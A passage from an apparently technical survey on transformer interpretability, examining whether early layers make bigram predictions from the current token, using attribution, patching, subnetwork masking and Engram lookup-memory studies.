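The split also hides interactions between the current token and the context. If B's early logits were 3 and 1 instead of 1 and 3, the current token would still explain 80%. But moving from context 1 to context 2 would raise the logit after A and lower it after B, so neither context would favour the candidate in general. Detecting this interaction requires putting every token in every context.

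That design also has a drawback, since many of the combinations are implausible. "Barack" occurs mostly in political text, so an estimate of the token's effect from its natural occurrences would include some of the effect of politics. Putting "Barack" into recipes avoids this problem but again gives the model unusual input.

The choice may partly explain why measured shares differ so widely. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) analysed words in six models and found that a word's identity accounted for 19% to 38% of the variance in its states, while 56% to 72% was specific to the context. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) substituted different tokens at a fixed position in the same contexts, using a 12-layer model built like GPT-2. He measured the variance of what attention reads at that position. The token necessarily accounted for all of this variance in the first layer, and for 61% to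 98% of it in later layers. The two studies used different models and measured different quantities, so their results don't contradict each other.

Oskin also compared the input to a layer's attention with the input to the MLP after it. The drop in the token's share from the first to the second measures how much context the layer's attention adds. This drop was 0.01 in the first layer and peaked at 0.54 in the second. In five variants of the model that differed only in their MLPs, it also peaked in the first half of the network, though sometimes after the second layer.

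These are measurements of internal states. None of the blocking or swapping experiments splits a vocabulary readout this way at every depth, and that measurement seems to be missing from the literature.

Anyone who fills the gap will have to check which effects the variance share includes. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that the current token and the task's identity together explained most of the variance in states when the context was long, especially in later layers. The model had to infer the task from earlier tokens, so context could have a large influence even though the remaining variance was small.

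The choice of positions also matters, because an apparent difference between layers can come from the kinds of token a text contains. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) perturbed early or late layers and compared the damage on mathematical solutions with the damage on encyclopedia prose. Blank spaces made up 5.3% of the tokens to be predicted and strongly affected the comparison. By the paper's formula, the sign of the comparison would reverse if their share fell below about 4.4%.

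### Choosing a bigram baseline

To decide whether a readout is a bigram prediction, a researcher also needs a bigram prediction to compare it with. Averaging the model's final logits over many contexts that end in the same token seems a natural way to get one, but it gives a different distribution. If context $c$ precedes token $a$ with probability $P(c \mid a)$, the bigram prediction is

$$P(b \mid a) = \sum_c P(c \mid a)\, P(b \mid a, c).$$

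This is an average of probabilities. Applying softmax to averaged logits gives a rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities instead.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible after "Barack", and that two contexts are equally common. "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 in one and 0.40 in the other, so the bigram prediction is their average, 0.695. The logit of "Obama" relative to its competitor is 4.60 in the first context and −0.41 in the second. These average to 2.09, which softmax turns into 0.89, higher than 0.695 because averaging logits gives too much weight to the confident context. In a larger vocabulary, a token that is likely in one context but nearly impossible in another can end up with a probability close to zero when the logits are averaged.

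Each token's contexts must also appear at their natural frequencies. If an experiment gives every token the same set of contexts, averaging the probabilities still doesn't produce the bigram prediction.

Running averaged states through the rest of the network introduces another error, because a nonlinear function of an average differs from the average of its outputs. Adler and colleagues found that applying each MLP to a token's average state lowered cosine similarity by about 0.02 to 0.03 per layer in GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3. The error was larger in two Llama models and made the predictions of average states distinctly worse.

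The two usual baselines are a bigram table counted from a corpus and the model's own output when it receives the token alone. The corpus table records which tokens follow a given token, but it requires text similar to the training data and gives poor estimates for rare tokens. Its counts also reflect the contexts in which the token normally occurs, so they don't predict what the network would compute without those contexts.

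The model's output on the token alone comes from the network being studied, but it predicts what follows the token at the start of a text. Few texts start with "of", so the model has to extrapolate. The first position is also abnormal in itself. Tuomi measured a length of 941 for the first token's state at layer 8 of Phi-2, compared with about 45 for other tokens. Adler and colleagues put an opening marker before the token, which keeps the token out of the first position.

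Comparing a readout with a table of corpus bigram counts tests whether it matches a bigram prediction, while running the model without the context tests whether the readout depends on the current token alone. A readout can pass either test and fail the other. Context might help the model reach a word's usual successor, and a computation that uses only the current token might produce a list that resembles no bigram table. For the first test, the model's own final probabilities, averaged over natural occurrences of the token, are probably a better standard than corpus counts, because using them removes the differences between the model and the corpus.

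### Adding up the contributions

Direct logit attribution, the split of a logit into the amounts added by the embedding, the heads and the MLPs, needs only one normal run. The researcher saves each component's output $v$, freezes the scale $\sigma$ of the normalization at its value for the readout in question, and computes the term

$$\frac{w_b \cdot v}{\sigma},$$

where $w_b$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $b$, including the fixed weights of the normalization. The terms up to layer $\ell$ add up exactly to the readout there (apart from any constant offset).

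A component's term may not equal the amount that the readout would lose without that component. Oskin tested this on the final output by removing the components (single MLP units or single channels of an attention head) with the largest contributions. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components changed their outputs and made up for much of the loss.

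Percentages are even less reliable, because contributions cancel. If the embedding adds 10 to a logit, an MLP subtracts 9 and a head adds 1, the total is 2. The head supplies half of that total but only 5% of the combined size of the contributions. In Oskin's model, a median of 53 components accounted for 90% of the net logit, but reaching 90% of the absolute contributions took 23,971 of the 46,080 components. Attention's share also depends on what is counted. Among the components that carried the prediction, it was 27% when Oskin counted channels and 45% when he counted whole heads.

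The direct path is the only term that certainly belongs to the token-only route. Oskin estimated its effect alone by zeroing every MLP unit and attention channel at the current position. The remaining embedding still produced the same top token in 12% of 150 fairly confident predictions.

He also combined attribution with a form of context swapping. He collected pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but ended in different confident predictions. At the position where a token lost, the support from its sixteen strongest supporters was still a median of 60% of what it was where the token won, but the other token received more. Most of the support for a prediction can therefore remain when the wider context changes, although the four shared tokens may account for much of it.

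#### Who gets credit for an MLP's output

An attribution table doesn't separate a readout into direct-path and attention-derived parts, because an MLP that receives attention output combines it with information from the current token. For example, a hidden unit might output the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and zero otherwise. If it receives 2 from the current token and 2 from an attention head, it outputs 1, but with either input alone it would output zero. The table lists this output under "MLP", though it requires both inputs.

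*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) divides every state into one vector per input token and a bias-like remainder. It handles the MLPs by replacing the activation function with a straight line that fits it near the actual input. For the hidden unit above, this assigns 2 to the current token, 2 to the context and −3 to the remainder. These parts add up to 1, but the 2 assigned to the current token is not what the token would produce alone.

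*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) tracks how tokens mix through successive attention layers, because a state in the middle of the network no longer represents only the token at its position. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out, the method does not split up the contributions of the MLPs. This avoids an arbitrary division but leaves a large part of the logit unexplained.

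#### Neurons that detect a single token

Some MLP neurons can be assigned to the token-only route by observing when they are active. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's activation function outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, so each neuron is clearly on or off. The researchers called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and the neuron was active at least 95% of the time when one of those was the current token.

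The largest model had 5,351 token-detecting neurons. The tokens that one neuron detects are usually variants of a word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Voita and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. A "weather" neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which could plausibly follow "weather", and lowers the logit of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the logits of the tokens that activate them.

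This is the clearest evidence so far that MLPs make bigram-like contributions in trained models. It also suggests one way the input token disappears from early readouts. The detectors are spread over many layers. No layer of the largest model detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detect over 10,000. If bigram knowledge is also spread across layers, a readout might gradually become more bigram-like without information from the context.

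The evidence is limited in two ways. Voita and colleagues recorded whether each neuron was active, but not how strongly, so context could still change the size of its contribution. They also found neurons that detect pairs and triples of tokens in the same part of the network. Those neurons need information from earlier positions, so not all of the early MLP computation belongs to the token-only route.

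### Tracing paths

Direct logit attribution does not measure how a head affects the output by changing what later components do. Activation patching can detect such indirect effects. *MicroLens* (2026) describes it as replacing an internal value with the value from another prompt and measuring the effect.

Path patching replaces the context along only one path through the model. The researcher runs the model on the original text and on a contrasting text, then reruns it on the original with one change: a chosen component receives another component's output from the contrasting text. Everything off that path keeps its original value. If both texts have the same current token, the change in the readout is the effect of context along that path.

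The method assumes that the two texts differ only in what the researcher wants to study, and its results can depend on which contrasting text the researcher chooses. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, illustrate this with prompts about an event that lasted from one year to another, where GPT-2 small has to predict a later year. Earlier researchers had used a contrasting prompt whose first year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the heads that matter for the original prompt matter just as much for this one, since the second year still has to be later than the first. When the first year ended in "00", those heads became less important and so seemed specific to the task.

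Attribution graphs estimate the strength of many paths at once. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work builds these graphs from features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that people can often interpret. It freezes the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did, and also the normalization scales, so that the direct effects between features add up along paths.

In such a graph, a path that stays at the current position looks independent of context, even if context has changed the frozen attention weights along it. For example, earlier tokens might reduce a head's attention weight on the current position from 0.6 to 0.1. The graph would attribute the remaining contribution to the current token without showing that context had cut it to a sixth.

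A similar problem affects methods based on slopes. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the effect of a small change after layer $\ell$ on the final state as

$$\prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \big(I + J_M^k\big)\big(I + J_A^k\big),$$

where $I$ leaves the change as it is, and $J_M^k$ and $J_A^k$ are the slopes of the MLP and the attention part of layer $k$. Multiplying this out gives one term per path, and the logit lens keeps only the term $I$. Dropping every term that contains a $J_A^k$ would seem to leave the later token-only computation. However, each MLP slope depends on the state at which one measures it, and that state already contains context.

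#### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita's own method also treats attention weights as constants, but it needs no contrasting text. It starts from the final state and works down the network, keeping only the connections that contributed enough to the state above them. If a state $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ is its share of the total proximity, where

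$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.

For example, let the old state be (4, 1), and let one head add (0, 3) and another add (−1, 0). The new state is (3, 4), which has a length of 7 by this measure. The old state and the first head's vector are each 4 away from the new state, so each has a proximity of 3 and an importance of 50%. The second head's vector is 8 away and has an importance of zero, even though it reduced the first entry by a quarter. The measure can therefore miss components that suppress something.

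The method takes 5 seconds on a task that takes an automated patching method 8 minutes. This speed allowed Ferrando and Voita to study ordinary text rather than special prompts. In 1,000 sentences processed by Llama 2-7B, both attention and the MLPs contributed most in the lower part of the network, although the last MLP was also very important. The heads that mainly read the previous token were almost always the most important in their layers, and heads that join the pieces of words were prominent in the lower layers. So attention brings in local context early here too. But the method does not divide up each MLP's output, and it measures how much a component contributes to a state, not how much it changes a vocabulary readout.

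The amount of processing also varies greatly between positions, which an average over all positions would hide. At the first full stop in a text, almost all components in the middle of Llama 2-7B had near-zero importance, and the state passed through most of the network nearly unchanged. For later positions, this full stop played much the same role as the marker that opens a text.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) used another attribution method to estimate the importance of each word in a ten-word window at each layer. In all the models, the most recent input became more important in deeper layers, which doesn't fit a simple sequence where early layers use the current word and later layers use more distant ones. The increase could include a continuing contribution from the current word, its immediate neighbours, or both.

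## Experiments that isolate or supply bigram knowledge

Researchers can also change the model instead of its input. Chang and Bergen searched trained models for a small set of weights that makes bigram predictions on its own. Others have built models with a lookup table for short token sequences and checked whether the models' readouts approach the final prediction in earlier layers.

### Training a mask over the weights

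Chang and Bergen define a bigram subnetwork as a set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions when every other weight is zero. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so they used continuous sparsification. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) introduced this method to shrink networks, and trained the weights while learning which ones to keep. Chang and Bergen wanted to examine an existing model, so they froze its weights and learned only which to keep, as *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) had done.

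The method gives each weight an adjustable number $m_i$ and multiplies the weight by a mask value

$$M_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i/\tau}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Every $m_i$ starts at 0, so every mask value starts at 0.5. The temperature $\tau$ shrinks by a factor of 1.001 at each training step. If it starts at 1, then an $m_i$ of 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51 at first and more than 0.999 after 5,000 steps, while −0.05 ends up below 0.001. The mask therefore begins as a set of dials that gradient descent can turn smoothly and ends as a set of on-off switches. Training took roughly 5,000 to 10,000 steps.

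For a text $x$ that ends in token $a$, the loss is

$$-\sum_b P(b\mid a)\log q_M(b\mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_i M_i ,$$

where $q_M$ is the masked model's prediction and $|M|$ is the number of mask values. The first term is lowest when the masked model matches the bigram table. The second charges for every weight kept. With $\lambda = 100$, keeping 1% of the weights costs as much as one nat of prediction error. Chang and Bergen tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000.

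The mask doesn't cover the embedding, the unembedding or the normalization weights, so these keep their trained values in every subnetwork.

### How large the subnetworks are, and where they lie

In all eight models that Chang and Bergen tested, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with the bigram table's at above 0.95, far more strongly than the full model's did. Larger subnetworks matched the bigram table better up to roughly 10 million weights, and this limit was about the same in models of very different sizes. For closer study, Chang and Bergen chose much sparser subnetworks that matched the table almost as well.

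| Model | Weights kept | Share of non-embedding weights | Surprisal correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 |

The subnetworks can be far smaller than a full table of word pairs because the trained embeddings already contain much of the necessary information. A correlation of 0.96 leaves about 8% of the variance in surprisal unexplained.

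The first MLP holds more of the subnetwork than any other single component, which fits the idea that an early MLP computes bigram predictions from the current token. However, the same concentration appears in an untrained model with random weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that gradients may be larger in early layers, which would concentrate the mask there. The subnetwork's location therefore partly reflects the search method and the architecture, so it can't by itself establish where training stored the bigram knowledge.

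In the fully trained Pythia 1B, attention layers hold 17.9% of the subnetwork's weights: 11.6% are in the matrices that determine what a head moves, and 6.3% are in those that determine where it attends. Attention weights can contribute to a bigram prediction when a position attends to itself. They might also supply a nearly constant vector, because a head with no query or key weights spreads its attention evenly over the text, and the average of many tokens' vectors changes little from one passage to another.

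The mask's concentration in the first MLP can be consistent with Voita and colleagues' finding that neurons for particular tokens are spread over many layers of the OPT models. The penalty favors a mask that makes bigram predictions with few weights, so the mask can leave out other components that contribute to them. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that other, redundant weights might serve the same function.

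### The rotation in the first layer

The first layer of the full models abruptly rotates states away from the embeddings and towards the final states. The rotation angles come from the eigenvalues of the fitted linear maps, which are complex numbers $a \pm bi$. The size of an eigenvalue is how much the map stretches a plane, and its angle is how far the map turns it. For example, a pair $1 \pm i$ stretches a plane by a factor of 1.41 and turns it by 45 degrees. Chang and Bergen took the median angle and ignored the stretching, reasoning that a feature keeps its direction when its length changes.

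The bigram subnetworks show a similar jump. In the Pythia 160M subnetwork, the first layer raises the rotation back to the embeddings from 0 to 47.0 degrees and lowers the rotation to the final states from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model show a much smaller jump. The Pythia 1B subnetwork recreates the jump to a smaller degree, but it reproduces the full model's pattern of which layers resemble each other.

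A subnetwork trained to ignore everything except the current token can produce much the same sudden change that the full models undergo in their first layer, so the change doesn't require context. Attention may still contribute to it in the full models.

### Removing the subnetwork

A subnetwork may be able to make bigram predictions without the full model depending on it. To test this dependence, Chang and Bergen set only the subnetwork's weights to zero. The loss rose sharply, and the generated text degenerated into repetitions of one frequent token. Zeroing a random set of weights of the same size, distributed the same way over the parts of the model, had almost no effect.

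The contrast is striking given that the removed weights make up only 0.17% of the layers, but the random control matches their number and location, not their magnitude. A mask limited to so few weights would presumably favour large ones, and removing large weights should do more damage whatever their purpose.

The collapse is also too complete to show that the model lost bigram knowledge in particular. A model that had lost only bigram knowledge should still be able to copy a name from earlier in the text, but this one can only repeat a single token. It has lost much more, presumably because later layers depend on what these weights write into the residual stream. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the whole first layer is also catastrophic.

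Chang and Bergen also trained "optimal" subnetworks to imitate the model's own output instead of a bigram table. When these subnetworks were allowed only a few weights, their predictions correlated better with bigrams than with the model they were imitating. Bigram predictions are evidently a good use of very few weights. In Pythia 1B, 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork's weights were also in the optimal subnetwork, which contained 0.93% of all non-embedding weights. That is 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance, so chance overlap is about 2.5%. It exceeds 0.93% because both subnetworks concentrate in the same parts of the model. Removing the bigram subnetwork harmed the model about as much as removing a slightly larger optimal one, and sometimes more.

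### Finding a subnetwork or building one

Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so a mask might build a bigram predictor out of weights that did not originally form one. Chang and Bergen checked this by searching for subnetworks in models with random weights. The table shows how strongly the subnetworks' surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals when the search did not penalize subnetwork size.

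| Layers | Embedding and unembedding | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random | Trained | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Random | Random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |

With trained embeddings, random layers work almost as well as trained ones. The earlier controls without any layers showed that the embeddings alone are not enough, but applying the mask to untrained weights can apparently supply the missing computation.

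*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), which uses masks of this type as probes, proposes that an ideal probe should score high on a trained model and low on one with reset weights. Chang and Bergen's mask doesn't pass this test for the layers. The 2021 paper also measures a probe's complexity by the number of bits needed to describe it. Even the sparse mask for Pythia 1B, which picks 1.4 million weights out of 805 million, takes about 15 million bits to specify, enough to store a good deal of bigram knowledge in the choice of weights itself.

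The comparison is not quite fair to the sparse subnetworks, because without a penalty most masks keep about half of all the weights, which gives the search much more freedom. A better test, which Chang and Bergen don't report, would search for a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights in random layers with trained embeddings. If the correlation fell well below 0.959, the trained layers would have to contain something that masking random weights can't easily produce.

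They concede that a mask may be too strong a probe, and they do not claim that full models make intermediate bigram predictions. On the first concern, they reply that the weights are not an arbitrary choice, because removing them does damage and they overlap with optimal subnetworks. This is reasonable, but it addresses the importance of the weights rather than what the state after the first MLP contains.

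The MLP's nonlinearity makes that gap hard to close. Suppose a hidden unit receives 3 through the weights that the mask keeps and −4 through those it removes. The unit is active in the subnetwork but inactive in the full model, so the subnetwork can make a prediction that the full model never computes at that point. Chang and Bergen are right not to claim more than their experiment shows, which is that the trained model contains the weights for a compact bigram predictor and depends heavily on them.

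### Short patterns before long ones

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at different stages of training. They fitted a curve to the results for several subnetwork sizes to estimate the correlation available to a subnetwork of a given size. In Pythia 1B, the full model's predictions came closest to bigrams early in training and then moved away. The subnetworks reached their best fit around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps later, so the model was still getting better at bigrams after its output had started to move away from them.

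After that, the ability became less compact. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights would reach about 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. The subnetwork's weights also spread over more layers and increasingly into attention, although the first MLP kept the largest share throughout. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model gradually reuses some of the weights for subtler predictions.

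The early peak in the full model is part of a broader pattern, which Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) observed using artificial text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated some of the text from the token frequencies in Pythia's training data and some from the data's bigram table. No predictor can have a lower average loss than the bigram table on text generated from that table. If a model's loss on this text rises during training, the model has started to predict patterns that the text doesn't contain.

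The Pythia models' loss on both kinds of text fell to a low between steps 64 and 256, with the low for token frequencies coming first. It rose until about step 1,000, as the models moved on to longer patterns, and then fell again. By then, the largest model's loss also decreased from the beginning of each text to the end, so the model was probably inferring from context that only short patterns applied. This second fall depends on context, although it looks like a return to bigram predictions. In smaller models, the loss later started to rise again.

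*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) follows the same progression on real sentences in more than 1,400 checkpoints. It compares each model's log-probabilities for words with those of n-gram predictors, which predict each word from the previous $n-1$ words. The correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by the correlations with progressively longer sequences. The correlations for short sequences declined after their peaks.

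The order was the same in Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers and carry earlier text forward in a running state instead of using attention. The way transformers use attention therefore can't fully explain the order. It seems more likely to arise because short patterns are frequent in text and easy to learn. Im and colleagues derived one way this can happen in an attention-only transformer, where the bigram term appears first in the gradient.

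*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows a similar sequence in a toy transformer whose first layer has two heads. Each training text had its own randomly chosen transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the text. On the first plateau in training, both heads attended to the previous token and the model behaved as a bigram estimator. Later, one head shifted to the token two positions back, and the model became a trigram estimator. Even the bigram stage needed attention here, because no fixed table of token pairs would work for every text.

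None of this establishes an order across layers. A model could learn bigrams first in training and still spread them across all its layers, and Chang and Bergen's subnetworks moved roughly in that direction.

### Giving a model a lookup table

Engineers can give a model a place to store knowledge of short patterns instead of searching for that knowledge inside it. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, did this with a module called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that a transformer has no way to look anything up, so it must use several layers to reconstruct what a table could deliver in one step. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model generated descriptions of its own internal state at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The descriptions were of a country in the first two layers, of a royal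 title by layer 4, and of Diana only at layer 6.

Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens at each position, after merging variants such as capitalised and lower-case forms. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each sequence into row numbers in large tables of trained vectors. Different sequences can land on the same row, so the module uses several hashes for each length and joins the results into one vector, $e_t$. It then adds this vector to the residual stream through a gate:

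$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the mask, and $d$ is the length of the state. (The full module also has a short convolution that mixes in the retrieved vectors from a few preceding positions.) The gate compares the retrieved vector with the current state and can suppress it when the two don't fit. In the trained model, the gate opened most at the ends of fixed phrases and names, such as "Alexander the Great".

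Engram's shortest key is a pair of tokens, the current one and the one before it, whereas a bigram prediction uses only the current token. The module therefore supplies a small amount of context without attention, so it belongs to neither the token-only route nor the context route.

Single-token lookups don't seem to help. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) gave a small model a memory table trained with a larger model. A single-token version brought no benefit and slightly worsened the training loss, whereas the version with longer keys improved the model. This makes sense because the embedding matrix is already a lookup table for single tokens.

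#### Earlier readouts

Cheng and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, one with Engram and one without. Such models store many alternative MLPs in each layer and run only a few of them for any token. Engram's memory replaced some of these MLPs, so the total number of parameters and the number active per token stayed the same. The loss on held-out text was 1.622 with Engram and 1.634 without it, and the model with Engram scored higher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

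The KL divergence between each layer's logit-lens readout and the model's own final output was consistently lower with Engram, and the difference was greatest in the early layers. *User as Engram* (2026) found the same effect in a small GPT-2-style model, whose predictions settled in earlier layers than those of an otherwise identical model without the memory.

The logit lens is least reliable in these layers. A memory vector that aligns well with $W_U$ would lower the divergence even if the rest of the computation were no further along. Cheng and colleagues therefore also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't depend on the vocabulary. It measures whether inputs that resemble each other in one set of states also do so in another. By this measure, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the other model.

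This evidence is better but still limited. The states came from the last tokens of named entities, where a lookup should help most, so the gain of seven layers may not apply to ordinary words. The method also averages the positions of the five most similar layers. Even a model compared with itself would probably get a value near 3 for layer 1, because there are no layers below it to average in. This inflates the apparent gain at the bottom layers but has little effect at layer 5.

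#### Keys taken from internal states

Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, replaced the token keys with keys that the model learns. Their module multiplies the state by a matrix and records one bit for each result, showing whether it is positive. It groups these bits in fours, so each group can take 16 values, and looks up the combination of a group's values at two or three consecutive positions. There are few enough combinations to give each its own row in the table without hashing.

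In a 24-layer model with this memory at layers 2 and 12, the logit-lens readout at layer 1, before the first lookup, was further from the final output than the baseline's. In most later layers it was closer. Measured by CKA, the gain in the middle layers was about two to three layers. The poorer readout at layer 1 might mean that the memory replaces some of the computation this layer usually does, or just that the layer's states align less well with $W_U$.

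Zheng and colleagues also tested the gain in depth by training a 23-layer model with the memory. It averaged 52.1% on five benchmarks, against 51.5% for the 24-layer baseline and 52.9% for the 24-layer model with memory. It did worse than the baseline on MMLU and PIQA. The drop on MMLU means little because both models scored about what guessing among four options would give. A more serious problem is that the comparison lacks a 23-layer model without memory, which would show how much one layer is worth.

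Adding single-position keys lowered the average score here too, from 48.3% to 47.0% in a separate comparison on four benchmarks. But these keys can still reflect the wider context, because by layer 2, and certainly by layer 12, attention has already added information to the state they are made from. The earlier readouts in this model therefore can't all be attributed to short token patterns.

### Do early layers normally do this work?

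Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram relieves early layers of reconstructing static patterns, which implies that ordinary models use some of their layers for this. Their most relevant evidence, which doesn't involve a lens, comes from placing a single memory module at different layers of a 12-layer model and comparing the losses. Layer 2 gave the lowest loss, 1.770 compared with 1.808 without memory, and the benefit shrank as the module moved deeper. This is what one would expect if the model had already reconstructed the patterns before reaching the module. Layer 1 was slightly worse than layer 2, probably because the gate needs some context to weight what the table returns.

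The memory evidently holds many facts as well as local patterns. When the researchers switched it off in the finished 27-billion-parameter model, scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81% and 93%. These drops overstate the memory's contribution, because the model had learned to rely on it. An ordinary model may use some of the depth that the memory frees to recall facts, not to join neighbouring tokens.

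*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports a counterexample in two models that mostly use Mamba layers. Both had an Engram-style memory, but training almost closed its gates, and their average value after pretraining was at most 0.0031. Deleting the memory's 1.77 billion parameters from the larger model changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

Vollmer offers two explanations. The layers before the first lookup contain convolutions that combine each position with the three before it, so the model already had the local patterns. Hash collisions may also have made the retrieved vectors too noisy to be useful. A third explanation is that the gate in these models depends on the current state but not on the retrieved vector, so it can't filter out a poor match. Cheng and colleagues found that their context-aware gate was one of the components whose removal hurt most. Vollmer ran no experiment to separate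 these causes.

If the convolutions are the reason, the failure supports the idea that a lookup table helps by replacing early local processing, since a model that gets this processing in another way would not need the table. Experiments by Kamoda and colleagues and by Busigin and Pinter, which added no memory, also support this idea because they found that early layers join the pieces of words. But this processing combines neighbouring tokens, which ordinarily requires attention. The success of lookup tables is therefore evidence that early layers use nearby context, and only weak evidence about whether they make predictions from the current token alone.

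## How the depth changes with the task

The layer at which context changes a readout depends partly on how much context is needed to predict the next word. After "Barack", a table of word pairs predicts the next word quite well. After "John gave a drink to", the same table would probably predict "the", and only the earlier text can supply the name of the person who got the drink. Comparing such tasks gives a rough idea of the depth at which context overrides the prediction from the current token alone. Researchers have used different lenses and thresholds, so their layer numbers are only roughly comparable.

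### Fixed pairs and function words

Some fixed pairs take almost no depth to predict. In GPT-2 Small, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first of 12 blocks onward. Balogh also recorded the block at which the right token first ranked top in the tuned lens's predictions. This happened at the first block for 6.2% of positions, at each of the next four for only 1.2% to 1.4%, and at each later block for 3% to 6%.

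In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) looked at what kinds of words the early guesses are. They ranked tokens by frequency in Wikipedia and applied the tuned lens to passages that broke off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of those common first-layer guesses had changed by the last layer, as had nearly all of the first-layer guesses that were rare tokens. The other three models, GPT2-XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, behaved similarly.

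Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model with too little context guesses common words first and refines the guesses later. That would make the earliest readout a unigram prediction, which ignores even the current token. But a bigram table would also guess mostly common words, because "the" is the most likely word after "of", "in" and many others. Most of its guesses would also be wrong, so the percentages can't distinguish the two. A better test would be whether the early guess changes when the current token does.

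The early guesses may also be an artifact of the lens. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early lists instead. Gupta and colleagues reasonably distrust the logit lens at this depth, and they defend the tuned lens with two checks. On average over many texts, the tuned lens gives each token about as much probability as the final layer does. When they retrained it with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut to a thousandth of its original size, "the" was still the second most common early guess.

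Neither check rules out a bias in the lens. A tuned lens that can extract nothing from the state falls back on the model's average prediction, so it would pass the first check perfectly. Learning that "the" is common takes little data, so a thousandth of the usual signal may be enough. A lens needs to fall back on word frequencies only at layers where it can't extract anything better from the state, so the bias need not show up at every layer, contrary to what Gupta and colleagues argue.

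This default also complicates their comparison of word types. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top at about layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. But a lens that outputs "the" by default will be right early whenever the final prediction is "the". Gupta and colleagues got a similar ordering when they recorded the layer after which the word stayed on top, but a default that happens to be right and is never displaced would also appear early on that measure. Function words evidently need less revision, but this doesn't show that the model has identified the next word as a determiner by layer 5.

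### Copying from earlier text

Word pairs are little help when the next word should repeat something from earlier in the text. In 2020, nostalgebraist gave the largest GPT-2 a text that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and continued "Other times, when people say". According to *interpreting GPT*, the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low until the last of the 48 layers. In another example, where the text repeated itself word for word several times, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network.

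An induction head could do this kind of copying by finding the earlier "say" and promoting the word that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer models, so copying is possible long before layer 48.

The delay in GPT-2 could mean that the heads that retrieve "plasma" are in late layers, or that an earlier head retrieved it in a form the logit lens can't read. One example with one lens isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually prominent in later layers, which fits the idea that the model keeps a rare word available there until a late head retrieves it.

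### Copying the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a harder copying task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John going to a store that stop after "John gave a drink to". Using path patching, they identified 26 heads that together reproduce 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

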